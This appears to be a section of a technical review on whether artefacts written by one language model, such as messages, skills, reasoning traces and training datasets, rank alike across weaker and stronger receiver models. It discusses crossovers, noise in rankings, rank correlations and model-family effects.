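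Their proof needs only one receiver. Adding a second one, which can only tell odd numbers from even ones, turns the example into a crossover:

| Receiver | Errors with the full context | Errors with the message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares numbers with a cut-off | 0% | 37.5% |
| Tells odd from even | 50% | 0% |

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a general way to measure what a limited reader can get from a text. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to carry out. The usable information that a text X gives about an answer Y is

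I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise about the answer that any method in V can achieve without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with the text. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the method assigns to the right answer. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Rewriting an artefact can make it more valuable to a receiver without adding any facts. Similarly, an enemy's encrypted messages carry a lot of mutual information about the enemy's plans, but almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the messages makes them usable without adding information in the ordinary sense.

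*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value can be negative for an individual case, meaning the reader would have done better without the text. The average over all cases cannot be negative, because V includes methods that ignore the text. Real receivers can still lose accuracy on average, because they don't always ignore text that misleads them.

The same two artefacts can rank in opposite orders for a weak and a strong receiver if the receivers have different sets V. The theory does not predict when this will happen, because nobody can list the prediction methods available to a large language model.

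### A stronger sender can help on one task and hurt on another

Xie and colleagues tested whether a stronger sender writes more useful messages. The receiver was always Qwen3.5-9B, and the sender was either another copy of it or the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B.

| Benchmark | No message | Message from the 9B sender | Message from the 80B sender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContextBench (code) | 63.3% | 56.5% | 77.5% |
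| ToolSandbox (tool use) | 88.9% | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| BFCL (function calls) | 98.0% | 91.0% | 75.0% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.9% |

The upgrade raised scores by 21 points on ContextBench and lowered them by 26 on ToolSandbox. On two other code benchmarks, a stronger sender added 52 and 9 points.

Their explanation is that a stronger sender's messages carry extra information but are also harder for the receiver to use. The information is worth more when the receiver's own view is missing a lot, and if the receiver can already see what it needs, the messages only add a burden. They prove that if the net effect varies continuously with how much is missing, is negative when little is missing and positive when much is missing, and changes sign only once (a single-crossing condition), then there is a single threshold of missing information above which the stronger sender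 helps. Those assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, so the case for a threshold rests on the data.

To estimate the threshold, Xie and colleagues used the receiver's accuracy without a message as a rough measure of how much its own view contained. In 22 combinations of receiver and benchmark, the fitted line was

effect of the stronger sender = 28.6 − 0.449 × accuracy without a message

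with both quantities in percentage points. The line predicts a benefit of about 20 points for a receiver that is right 20% of the time alone and a loss of about 12 points for one that is right 90% of the time. It explains about half of the variation. With 41 combinations, the estimated effect changed sign at an accuracy of 63% (95% interval 55% to 71%), and 34 of the 38 effects that were not zero fitted a single change of sign. Shrinking headroom could explain why the benefit falls towards zero, but not why it becomes a loss.

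Some results don't fit the threshold. On τ-bench, the receiver was right only 13.9% of the time alone, yet the stronger sender did not help. This is weak evidence, because the two senders differed by only 2 steps out of 72. Some of the GPT results contradict the threshold more clearly. On ContextBench, GPT-5.4-nano was right on 49.3% of steps alone, 87.3% with messages from another copy of itself, and only 78.3% with messages from the stronger GPT-5.4. On ToolSandbox, it was right 75.7% of the time alone, 96.0% with messages from another copy of itself, and 100% with messages from GPT-5.4.

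In the Qwen comparison, the same model read every message while the task changed, and with it how much the receiver needed to be told, so this also isn't a crossover between weak and strong receivers. In a separate test on 20 ToolSandbox steps, three GPT models read parts of stored messages from a Qwen sender. Their average accuracy fell from 88.3% when they saw the first 4 tokens of each message to 25.0% when they saw up to 128. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three, ended at the same 25% as the weakest. Xie and colleagues had favoured steps on which the messages had already failed, so the size of the drop is not typical. But the result suggests that some of these messages were bad for every reader, weak or strong.

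### Skills passed between models

A better test gives the same artefacts to receivers of different strengths. Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, had models develop skills from their own practice attempts and then gave those skills to other models. These are the results on spreadsheet tasks, averaged over three separately developed sets of skills:

| Receiver | No skill | Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skills from Gemini-3.5-Flash |
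| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | 33.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3% | 37.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% | 63.4% | 76.6% |

The 4B model's skills cut Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. They contained workarounds for the small model's problems, such as writing Python commands on a single line, which kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. They also called for repeated checks that could use up Gemini's allowance of steps before it finished. The 4B model's skills were the worst of the three for every receiver, including the 4B model itself. Testing with either a weak or a strong receiver would therefore identify the same skills to avoid, although strong receivers' scores can fall further.

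The other two columns do contain a crossover. Four of the receivers did better with skills from the 27B model than with Gemini's, by 10 points for the weakest receiver, but Gemini did 13 points better with its own. This may be more because Gemini's skills suit Gemini than because Gemini is a strong receiver.

On mathematics, whether Gemini's skills or the 4B model's worked better varied with the receiver, but not in line with the receiver's strength. Gemini's skills were ahead by 12.9 points with the 4B model as receiver, behind by 8.0 with the 9B model, ahead by 2.5 with the 27B model and behind by 11.3 with Gemma. All five receivers had similar baselines on these tasks, between 28% and 34%, so the baselines could not have predicted which skills would suit each receiver.

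### The same advice at three levels of detail

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, came closer to the example of the note and the guide. They wrote the same advice on simulated household tasks at three levels of detail. The concise advice on heating an object is one short sentence about opening the microwave, putting the object in and heating it. The detailed version lists six commands in order and warns about two common mistakes. These are the success rates for three sizes of Google's Gemma3:

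| Receiver | No skill | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7% | 12.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9% | 15.7% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4% | 36.4% | 35.0% | 44.3% |

The weakest model did best with the short text and failed every task with the detailed one, while the strongest model did best with the detailed text. This crossover runs in the opposite direction from the invented case and the expertise reversal effect. An ideal reader could reduce the detailed text to the short one, so the weakest model's failure must come from how it handles the longer text.

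The evidence for the crossover is stronger for the 4B model's decline than for the 27B model's gain. The percentages fit a set of 140 tasks, so the 4B model's successes fell from 17 to none, which is hard to attribute to chance. The 27B model's successes rose from 51 to 62, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors if the runs were independent.

Tests on four Qwen3 models support the same trend. Concise skills beat detailed ones by 3.6 points for the 4B model and 10.8 for the 8B, while detailed skills were ahead by 10.7 points for the 14B and 2.2 for the 32B. Comparisons with the moderate and no-skill conditions are less reliable for these models, because success rates by task type suggest those conditions used a different mix of tasks.

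Yu and colleagues then built a system that rewrites skills for a particular model. For an online shopping task, it produced opposite advice for two models. The 4B model tended to guess at similar colours, so its skill told it to leave any product not available in the exact colour. The 8B model tended to stop too early, so its skill told it to buy the closest match, which earns partial credit. The two models needed different artefacts because they failed in different ways, which a measure of general capability would not have revealed.

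Rewriting the shared skills for each model raised success on household tasks from 20.0% to 31.4% for the 4B model and from 41.4% to 65.7% for the 32B model. But the main comparison tested each set of skills only on the model it was written for, so it can't separate the benefit of fitting a skill to a particular model from the benefit of writing a generally better skill.

### Reasoning traces as training data

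The best-known claim of a crossover concerns traces used for training. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models, called students, on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison set long, reflective traces from a reasoning model against short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. The other set solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher against solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives each Qwen2.5 student's average score on five mathematics tests after training:

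| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger students did better with long ones. Four Llama students showed the same switch between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The evidence on teacher size is weaker, because the small teacher was clearly better only for the smallest students.

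Some of these differences come from very few problems. The 3B student scored 3.1 points higher with short traces than with long ones, and two extra problems on the 30-problem AIME account for 1.3 of those points. The same student scored higher still, 45.9, with a mixture of one part long traces to four parts short. Long traces therefore helped it when mixed with short ones, even though they were worse on their own.

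Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the Qwen experiments and also reported the students' scores from before training. In most cases, training had made the students worse, and they would have done better without either set of traces. The crossover therefore mostly reflected which traces did less damage.

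Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues had kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removes the stronger teacher's advantage of having more solutions. On the tasks where training helped, Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for signs of a crossover, where the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost its advantage as students grew. They found these signs on 8 of 11 tasks when comparing teachers of different sizes, but on only 2 of 10 when comparing short and long traces. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better. Most results come from single runs on small test sets, so results on individual tasks are unreliable, but crossovers depend on the task and on how the experimenter selects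 the data.

A larger comparison found crossovers that hardly mattered. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five students on traces from each of 11 teachers, repeating every combination three times. DeepSeek-R1's traces beat Nemotron-Super's for the largest student, Qwen-3-14B, by 77.1 to 72.2, but lost for the smallest, Qwen-2.5-3B, by 29.6 to 33.0. Student strength alone does not explain this reversal, because DeepSeek-R1's traces also won, by 28.1 to 23.7, for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which scored lowest with every teacher. But traces from Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, one of the smallest teachers, were within a point of the best result for every student, so using them for all five would have worked almost as well as choosing the best teacher for each.

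Yang, Lai and colleagues also looked for a way to predict, before training, which traces suit a student. For each token in a trace, they compute its surprise, which is high if the student gave the token a low probability, and its rank among all the tokens the student could have produced. They then divide the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprises. This ratio is low when the tokens are unexpected but still rank near the top of the student's options, so the trace offers something new without being too foreign. The ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 (ignoring sign) with students' scores after training. Surprise alone did worse because it favours traces the student could almost have written.

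The length of a teacher's answer doesn't reliably predict whether a weak student can use it. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers of nearly equal accuracy, one of which had learned to write much shorter answers. The student scored 58.96 with the ordinary teacher and 56.88 with the concise one, possibly because the short answers left out steps it needed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests more directly whether a solution suits a student, by showing the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can complete the rest.

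### Artefacts that suit weak and strong receivers alike

In many comparisons, the same artefact is better for everyone. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLOPT*, gave several GPT models skills written by people and skills that a model wrote in a single attempt:

| Receiver | Household tasks: no skill | Human-written | Model-written | Spreadsheets: no skill | Human-written | Model-written |
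| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 91.8% | 93.3% | 41.8% | 72.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 41.4% | 59.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.7% | 56.7% | 68.7% | 38.2% | 48.2% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73.1% | 56.7% | 65.7% | 36.1% | 42.9% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 34.3% | 29.9% | 65.7% | 23.5% | 41.8% | 33.6% |

On household tasks, the human-written skill raised GPT-5.5's score by 8 points and lowered GPT-5.4-mini's by 16, so whether it was better than no skill depended on the receiver. But all five receivers did better with the model-written skill than with the human-written one on these tasks, and all five did better with the human-written one on spreadsheets. The ranking of the two skills was also the same for every receiver on two question-answering benchmarks. It varied on the remaining two benchmarks, mathematics and questions about document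 images, but the differences there were at most 4.8 points and did not follow the models' strength.

Skills developed for one receiver often help others. A spreadsheet skill that Yang, Gong and colleagues optimised for GPT-5.4 improved every smaller GPT model they tried. The skill that Lan and colleagues adapted for GPT-5.4-mini helped the stronger GPT-5.4 slightly more than it helped GPT-5.4-mini. Spelling out a missing step may make a skill better in general. To show that two receivers need different versions, an experimenter has to test both versions on both receivers and find that each receiver does better with the version made for it.

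## Whether different receivers rank artefacts alike

A crossover involves only two artefacts and two receivers, but a dozen artefacts make 66 pairs, and two receivers may rank most of those pairs the same way and reverse a few. Researchers summarise the overall agreement with a rank correlation. In Pruthi and colleagues' study, the student models' rankings of explanation methods showed moderate to high agreement. For reasoning traces, the published figures range from close agreement to almost none, partly because of how researchers scored the traces.

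### Rank correlations and the top artefact

Suppose three receivers rank five sets of worked solutions, A to E, by gain:

| Receiver | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A | B | C | D | E |
| Second | B | A | C | E | D |
| Third | A | C | B | E | D |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares positions. If d is the difference between an artefact's positions in two rankings and n is the number of artefacts, then, without ties,

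ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Between the first and second receivers, four artefacts move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The first and second receivers order two of the ten pairs differently, A–B and D–E, so τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The share of pairs they order the same way is (1 + τ)/2, here 80%. Both τ and ρ range from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and average 0 for unrelated rankings. But τ is usually smaller, so a ρ from one experiment and a τ from another are not directly comparable.

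Neither measure shows whether two receivers agree on the best artefact. The first and third receivers also have a ρ of 0.8 and a τ of 0.6, but they both put A first, while the second receiver puts B first. That disagreement may make very little difference to the gain. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, measure this difference for training datasets with "top-k decision regret". For a single chosen artefact, the regret is the intended receiver's gain from its own best artefact minus its gain from the one that the test receiver ranked first. If the second receiver gains 15 points from B and 14 from A, choosing A for it because the first receiver ranked A first gives a regret of 1 point.

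A high τ is also weaker evidence of agreement when there are few artefacts. Two unrelated rankings reach a τ of 0.67 or more one time in six with four artefacts, and about one time in a thousand with 12.

### How noise alone lowers agreement

Two receivers can respond to artefacts in exactly the same way and still produce different rankings, because every measured gain contains random error. Suppose a receiver attempts 200 tasks, and an artefact repairs 30 failures and spoils 10 successes. The gain is 20/200, or 10 points. Each task contributes +1, −1 or 0, and the standard error depends on how much those contributions vary:

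standard error = √{[(30 + 10)/200 − 0.10²] / 200} ≈ 0.031

That is 3.1 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 points.

A ranking depends on the differences between artefacts, and those are noisy as well. Suppose a second artefact leads to a different result from the first on 36 of the 200 tasks, with 21 in favour of the first artefact and 15 in favour of the second. The first is ahead by 3 points, with a standard error of 3.0 points. The next table gives the agreement to expect from two receivers that share the same true difference, if each measures it with an independent standard error of 3 points:

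| True difference between two artefacts | Chance that one receiver orders them correctly | Chance that two receivers agree | Expected τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 points | 69% | 57% | 0.15 |
| 3 points | 84% | 73% | 0.47 |
| 6 points | 98% | 96% | 0.91 |

A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that two receivers really disagree when the artefacts are similarly useful. The errors in their scores are not fully independent if both receivers attempt the same tasks. A batch of tasks may happen to raise one artefact's score with both receivers, which increases their agreement on that batch but not on new tasks.

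Testing each receiver twice helps to separate noise from disagreement. If one receiver's two rankings correlate at 0.8 and the other's at 0.7, the highest correlation to expect between the receivers is roughly the square root of the product of those two correlations, or about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.7 would then be almost full agreement, while 0.3 would suggest that the receivers really respond differently.

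### Twelve senders and partial traces

Roytburg and colleagues had 12 senders work through competition mathematics problems (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the law school admissions test (LSAT). They kept the traces that reached the right answer and cut each one after every third sentence. The receiver continued each partial trace as if it were its own, with up to 1,024 tokens to finish. If the receiver gave no readable answer, the software added a prompt beginning "The answer is" and ran it again.

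A sender's score is the receiver's average accuracy over all the cuts. This measures aided accuracy, not gain, because it leaves out the receiver's attempt without a trace. Both measures would rank senders the same way if every sender were scored on the same problems, but it is unclear whether they were. Roytburg and colleagues say in one place that they used the problems every sender solved, and in another that they used the problems each sender solved itself. If the second description is right, weak senders were scored on easier problems. All receivers would find those problems easier, so they would agree more on the ranking for a reason unrelated to the quality of the traces.

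The main receivers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. OLMo-3-7B served as a somewhat stronger third. These are the Spearman correlations between their rankings of the 12 senders:

| Tasks | Phi and Llama | Phi and OLMo | Llama and OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| LSAT | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

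The average correlation is 0.86, which typically corresponds to a τ of about 0.67, meaning that about five pairs in six are in the same order. Individual correlations are imprecise because there are only 12 senders. The 95% interval for Phi and Llama on MATH runs from 0.41 to 0.92. Changing the tasks altered the ranking about as much as changing the receiver did. Rankings from different datasets, averaged over Phi and Llama, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.88.

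Working alone, Phi scored 27% and Llama 25% on GPQA, where chance is 25%, and both scored about 20% on the LSAT puzzles, where chance is also 20%. Yet their rankings of the senders agreed most closely on these two datasets. A receiver that scores near chance alone can evidently still rank senders consistently when the traces contain enough useful information.

Llama may rank senders much as Phi does without following much of their reasoning. On GPQA and LSAT, about 98% of Llama's continuations contained no readable answer until the software prompted for one, so its scores may largely reflect which answer a partial trace already pointed to. Removing the parts of traces in which the answer had appeared gave rankings that correlated with the originals at 0.92 on LSAT and 0.87 on MATH, but only 0.61 on GPQA, where Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from second place to ninth. Some of the agreement between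 Phi and Llama on GPQA therefore probably reflects which senders reveal the answer early.

Roytburg and colleagues also compared Phi with stronger receivers, using 151 of the MATH problems, all 448 GPQA questions and 301 of the LSAT puzzles:

| Receiver | Tasks | Accuracy alone, relative to the Phi–Llama average | Range of sender scores | Range with Phi | Correlation with Phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
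| Qwen2.5-14B | MATH | +4.9 points | 71–96% | 49–75% | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | +53.1 | 62–85% | 49–75% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, trace placed in its reasoning | MATH | +63.8 | 83–98% | 49–75% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B, trace placed in its response | MATH | +47.0 | 78–97% | 49–75% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPQA | +12.4 | 67–84% | 51–73% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | +28.4 | 74–92% | 51–73% | 0.81 |
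| Qwen2.5-14B | LSAT | +13.2 | 61–75% | 44–61% | 0.93 |

Llama-3.3-70B is the most informative case because it was far better than the small receivers at MATH and still ranked the senders much as Phi did. The stronger receivers' scores were higher and closer together, so noise could more easily hide the differences between senders. Agreement was lowest for Qwen3-4B with the trace in its reasoning, whose scores came closest to the ceiling. But close scores are only a partial explanation, since Qwen2.5-14B's correlation was highest on LSAT, where its scores had their narrowest range. Its modest preference for senders built on Qwen models may also have lowered some of the other correlations.

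### Four senders and complete traces

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, found much less agreement. In the revised version, they gave complete traces from four senders to seven receivers with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), science questions (ARC) and commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA). They scored each receiver by its repair rate, which covers only the questions it had failed alone.

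Rankings of senders by how much they helped were barely correlated across receivers (τ = 0.13). This corresponds to about 57% of sender pairs being in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Rankings of receivers by repair rate were much more consistent across senders (τ = 0.67). Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a trace's usefulness depends mostly on the receiver.

The contrast is partly a matter of spread. On GSM8K, the senders' repair rates were within 6 points of one another, while the receivers' ranged from 49% for Falcon3-10B to 99% for Llama3.1-70B. An error of a few points can easily reorder the senders but hardly affects the order of the receivers. The pattern reversed when Aggarwal and colleagues measured how often a receiver reached the sender's answer after reading its trace:

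| Measure | Spread between senders on GSM8K | Spread between receivers on GSM8K | Receivers' agreement about senders (τ, all benchmarks) | Senders' agreement about receivers (τ, all benchmarks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair rate | 6 points | 50 points | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Matching the sender's answer | 9 points | 2 points | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Matching the sender's answer is the same as aided accuracy when the sender is right, and it counts questions that the receiver could already solve. The same receivers therefore ranked the senders fairly consistently on one measure but with little consistency on the other. However, much of the 0.64 may come from a single sender, Llama3.1, whose traces had the lowest average on every benchmark. τ would still average 0.5 if all receivers put one sender last and ordered the other three at random.

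An earlier version of the paper used ten mostly smaller receivers and compared average results for the five weaker and five stronger ones. On the answer-matching measure, exactly one of the six pairs of senders changed order between the two groups on each of five benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, the senders in that pair were less than a point apart in one of the groups. But on ARC, DeepSeek-R1 was 4.6 points ahead of Phi4-Reasoning with the stronger receivers and 18.8 points behind with the weaker ones. This reversal looks real, and a similar one appeared on CommonsenseQA.

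In the revised version's ARC results, Gemma3-12B answered only 50 of the 757 questions correctly without help, or 7%, when guessing among four options would give about 25%. This baseline is most likely artificially low, which would let a trace "repair" a question just by showing the expected format.

The paper also gives two different sets of repair rates for the senders on ARC. In the text, they range from 53.8% for Phi4-Reasoning to 70.4% for DeepSeek-R1, which fits an overall average of about 64%. In a table of results by sender, they average about 77%. Judging by the totals, the text seems to weight each receiver equally while the table pools all the failed questions, though Aggarwal and colleagues do not confirm this. Gemma3-12B accounts for 707 of the 1,418 failures, so about half of the questions behind the pooled figure would come from the receiver with the suspect baseline. That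 baseline can't explain the low overall agreement between receivers, because Gemma3-12B is in only 6 of the 21 receiver pairs and the problem affects one of the four benchmarks.

### Why the two experiments disagree

No experiment has varied the differences between these two designs one at a time, so any explanation of why their results differ is an inference. The most obvious difference is in the senders. Roytburg and colleagues used 12, whose average scores spanned 26 points on MATH, 20 on GPQA and 16 on LSAT. Aggarwal and colleagues used four, whose repair rates spanned 6 points on GSM8K, 12 on CommonsenseQA and 17 on ARC.

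Close scores explain some of the low agreement, but probably not all of it. Apart from Gemma3-12B, the receivers failed an average of about 119 ARC questions each, so a repair rate of 64% has a standard error of about 4.4 points. If the senders were evenly spaced over 17 points and had the same true differences for every receiver, independent errors of that size would still leave an expected τ of about 0.6. On GSM8K, with senders evenly spaced over 6 points and 400 failures per receiver, the expected τ would be about 0.5. Both estimates are rough but well above 0.13.

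Scoring only failures may explain much of the rest, because each receiver fails different questions and so ranks the senders on a different test. From the same pool of GSM8K questions, Gemma2-2B solved 40 unaided and Phi4-14B solved 456, and the questions that Phi4-14B failed were probably harder. If one sender explains basic arithmetic best and another is better on the hardest problems, the two receivers would rank them differently even if they read every trace the same way. If a single run determined which questions counted as failures, regression to the mean would also produce some repairs whatever the trace, which would narrow the differences between senders.

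Complete traces may narrow them further, because receivers can copy the answers. Partial traces give the sender's reasoning more chance to affect the score, although they also reward senders that state the answer early. A direct test would score one set of traces in all four ways: partial and complete, on all questions and on failures alone.

### Ranking training data with small models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they choose training data. Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so they train small models and assume that the datasets would rank in the same order for a large one. The dataset corresponds to the artefact and the trained model to the receiver. The results are only an analogy for artefacts supplied in a prompt, because training changes the model's weights, but the experiments are much larger.

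*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets. The 150-million-parameter models ranked about 80% of dataset pairs in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models, equivalent to a τ of about 0.6. Agreement depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, but on BoolQ the only models that did noticeably better than chance were partly trained versions of the largest ones.

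Magnusson and colleagues trace much of this variation to the spread of scores between datasets and the noise between repeated runs. Even at the largest size, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points of accuracy for some datasets. Two code benchmarks were too hard for the small models' accuracy to differ between datasets, but ranking the datasets by the probability the models gave to the correct solution raised agreement from near chance to 80%.

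*Signal and Noise* tested the same explanation across benchmarks. The ratio between the spread of scores and the noise predicted whether a small model's ranking would hold at 1 billion parameters (correlation 0.79), but neither measure did so alone. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used models with 4 to 90 million parameters. Benchmark accuracy at that size is often noisy or no better than chance, so the paper proposes ranking datasets by other measures.

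Another criticism concerns how the small models are trained. Wang, Wu and colleagues note that *DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset, while developers tune the settings to the dataset they choose. They compared 23 datasets and tuned the large models separately for each one. When the small models used a standard learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, their rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with those of the large models. Much lower learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92. In one comparison, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same dataset, with no change in model size. For artefacts, the corresponding settings are the receiver's prompt, its length limit and whether it reasons before answering, so a ranking is specific to the receiver and those settings.

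Size can also reverse a ranking. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model did better when its training repeated a small dataset 36 times instead of 24, while an 80-million-parameter model did better with 24. The algebra behind that reversal also applies to receivers. Suppose artefact A beats artefact B by m points with a weak receiver, and moving to a strong receiver changes A's gain by a points and B's by b. The strong receiver does better with B if

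b − a > m

Testing the weak receiver on more tasks gives a more precise value of m, but learning anything about a or b requires testing another receiver.

### When one receiver's ranking is enough

A ranking must be repeatable with one receiver before it can be expected to hold for another. To check this, the experimenter can split the tasks in half at random and rank the artefacts separately on each half. If the two rankings differ widely, the experimenter needs more tasks or a less noisy score. Even if they agree, artefacts whose scores differ by less than about two standard errors are best treated as tied.

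The artefacts also need the same test: one set of tasks for all of them, scores for successes as well as failures, readable answers, and a check on whether the ranking stays the same when stated answers are removed. Using only failures is especially risky with a strong receiver. Llama3.1-70B answered every question in a new set of SVAMP-style questions correctly on its own, so Aggarwal and colleagues had no failures from which to calculate a repair rate.

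Even a precise ranking needs evidence that it transfers to other receivers. A small test is to give a second receiver, preferably one close in strength to the intended reader, a few artefacts from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. If their order stays the same by clear margins, it is reasonable to rank the remaining artefacts with the first receiver alone, as long as the tasks are similar and the artefacts are of the same kind. The close agreement between receivers on partial reasoning traces is little evidence about skills, where crossovers between models were sometimes large.

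How much agreement is necessary depends on the purpose of the ranking. If the aim is to discard the worst artefacts, a τ of 0.67 may be enough, because the reversals may all be among artefacts that are close together. Choosing the single best artefact is harder. On GPQA, the top two senders in Roytburg and colleagues' test scored 67.4% and 67.1%, a difference too small to settle which is better for other receivers. In such a case, testing both on the intended receiver takes little work and measures the regret directly.

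## Receivers from the same model family as the sender

Testing a ranking on a second receiver is less informative if that receiver is closely related to some of the senders. It may gain more from those senders because their writing is unusually easy for it to use, or gain less because it fails on the same problems they do.

Two models belong to the same family if they share a base model (the pretrained model from which developers make more specialised versions), share much of their training data, or are linked by distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs. Readers can't always tell a model's family from its name. OpenThinker-7B and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B are both Qwen2.5 models that their developers trained further, though neither has Qwen in its name. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it is related to both Qwen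 and DeepSeek models.

### Familiar text and shared errors

A receiver that continues a partial trace is likely to do better if the trace resembles what it would have written. Shared conventions also help when the sender skips a step, because a related receiver is more likely to fill in the same step the sender left out. Both effects would raise the repair rate.

When a sender and a receiver share errors, the sender has fewer chances to help or harm the receiver, so the gain moves towards zero. Suppose each solves 60 of 100 problems. If their errors are independent, the sender solves 60% of the receiver's 40 failures, or 24 problems, and fails 24 of the 60 that the receiver solves. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 76 problems, each of those counts falls from 24 to 12. Shared errors therefore lower the gain whenever the sender's help would have repaired more answers than it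 spoiled.

A standard measure of this overlap is error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. In the example, independent errors would give an expected agreement of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The observed agreement is 0.76, so error consistency is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. A value of 0 means errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

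Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined error consistency for multiple-choice questions. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, but their measure, CAPA, counts agreement only when both models favour the same option. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

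One study used CAPA, a measure of model similarity, to examine strong models trained on weaker models' answers. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, this training raised the strong models' accuracy by an average of 7.4 points, from 75.1%. The gain was smaller where the two models were more similar (correlation −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the models, so much of it may reflect that gap. The remaining correlation supports the idea that a sender has less to teach a receiver with the same blind spots, although these receivers were trained on the sender's answers rather than given artefacts in a prompt.

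### Reasoning traces from related senders

Roytburg and colleagues tested for a family effect with two receivers, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-Mini. Four of their 12 senders counted as Qwen-based: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Replacing the Phi receiver with Qwen raised these four by an average of 2.0 places in the ranking on competition mathematics, 1.0 on graduate-level science and 0.5 on logic puzzles. Their mathematics scores rose by 33.2 points, compared with 24.2 for the other eight senders (p = 0.008). Their science scores rose by 17.0 points, compared with 13.3 for the other eight (p = 0.028).

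This looks like a modest family preference, but the two receivers also differ in size and ability, so family may not be the only cause. The comparison group included OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which is derived from Qwen. It already ranked first or second with the small receivers, so its rank could hardly rise. Moving it to the Qwen group would lower that group's average rise in rank, even if the Qwen receiver could use its traces especially well.

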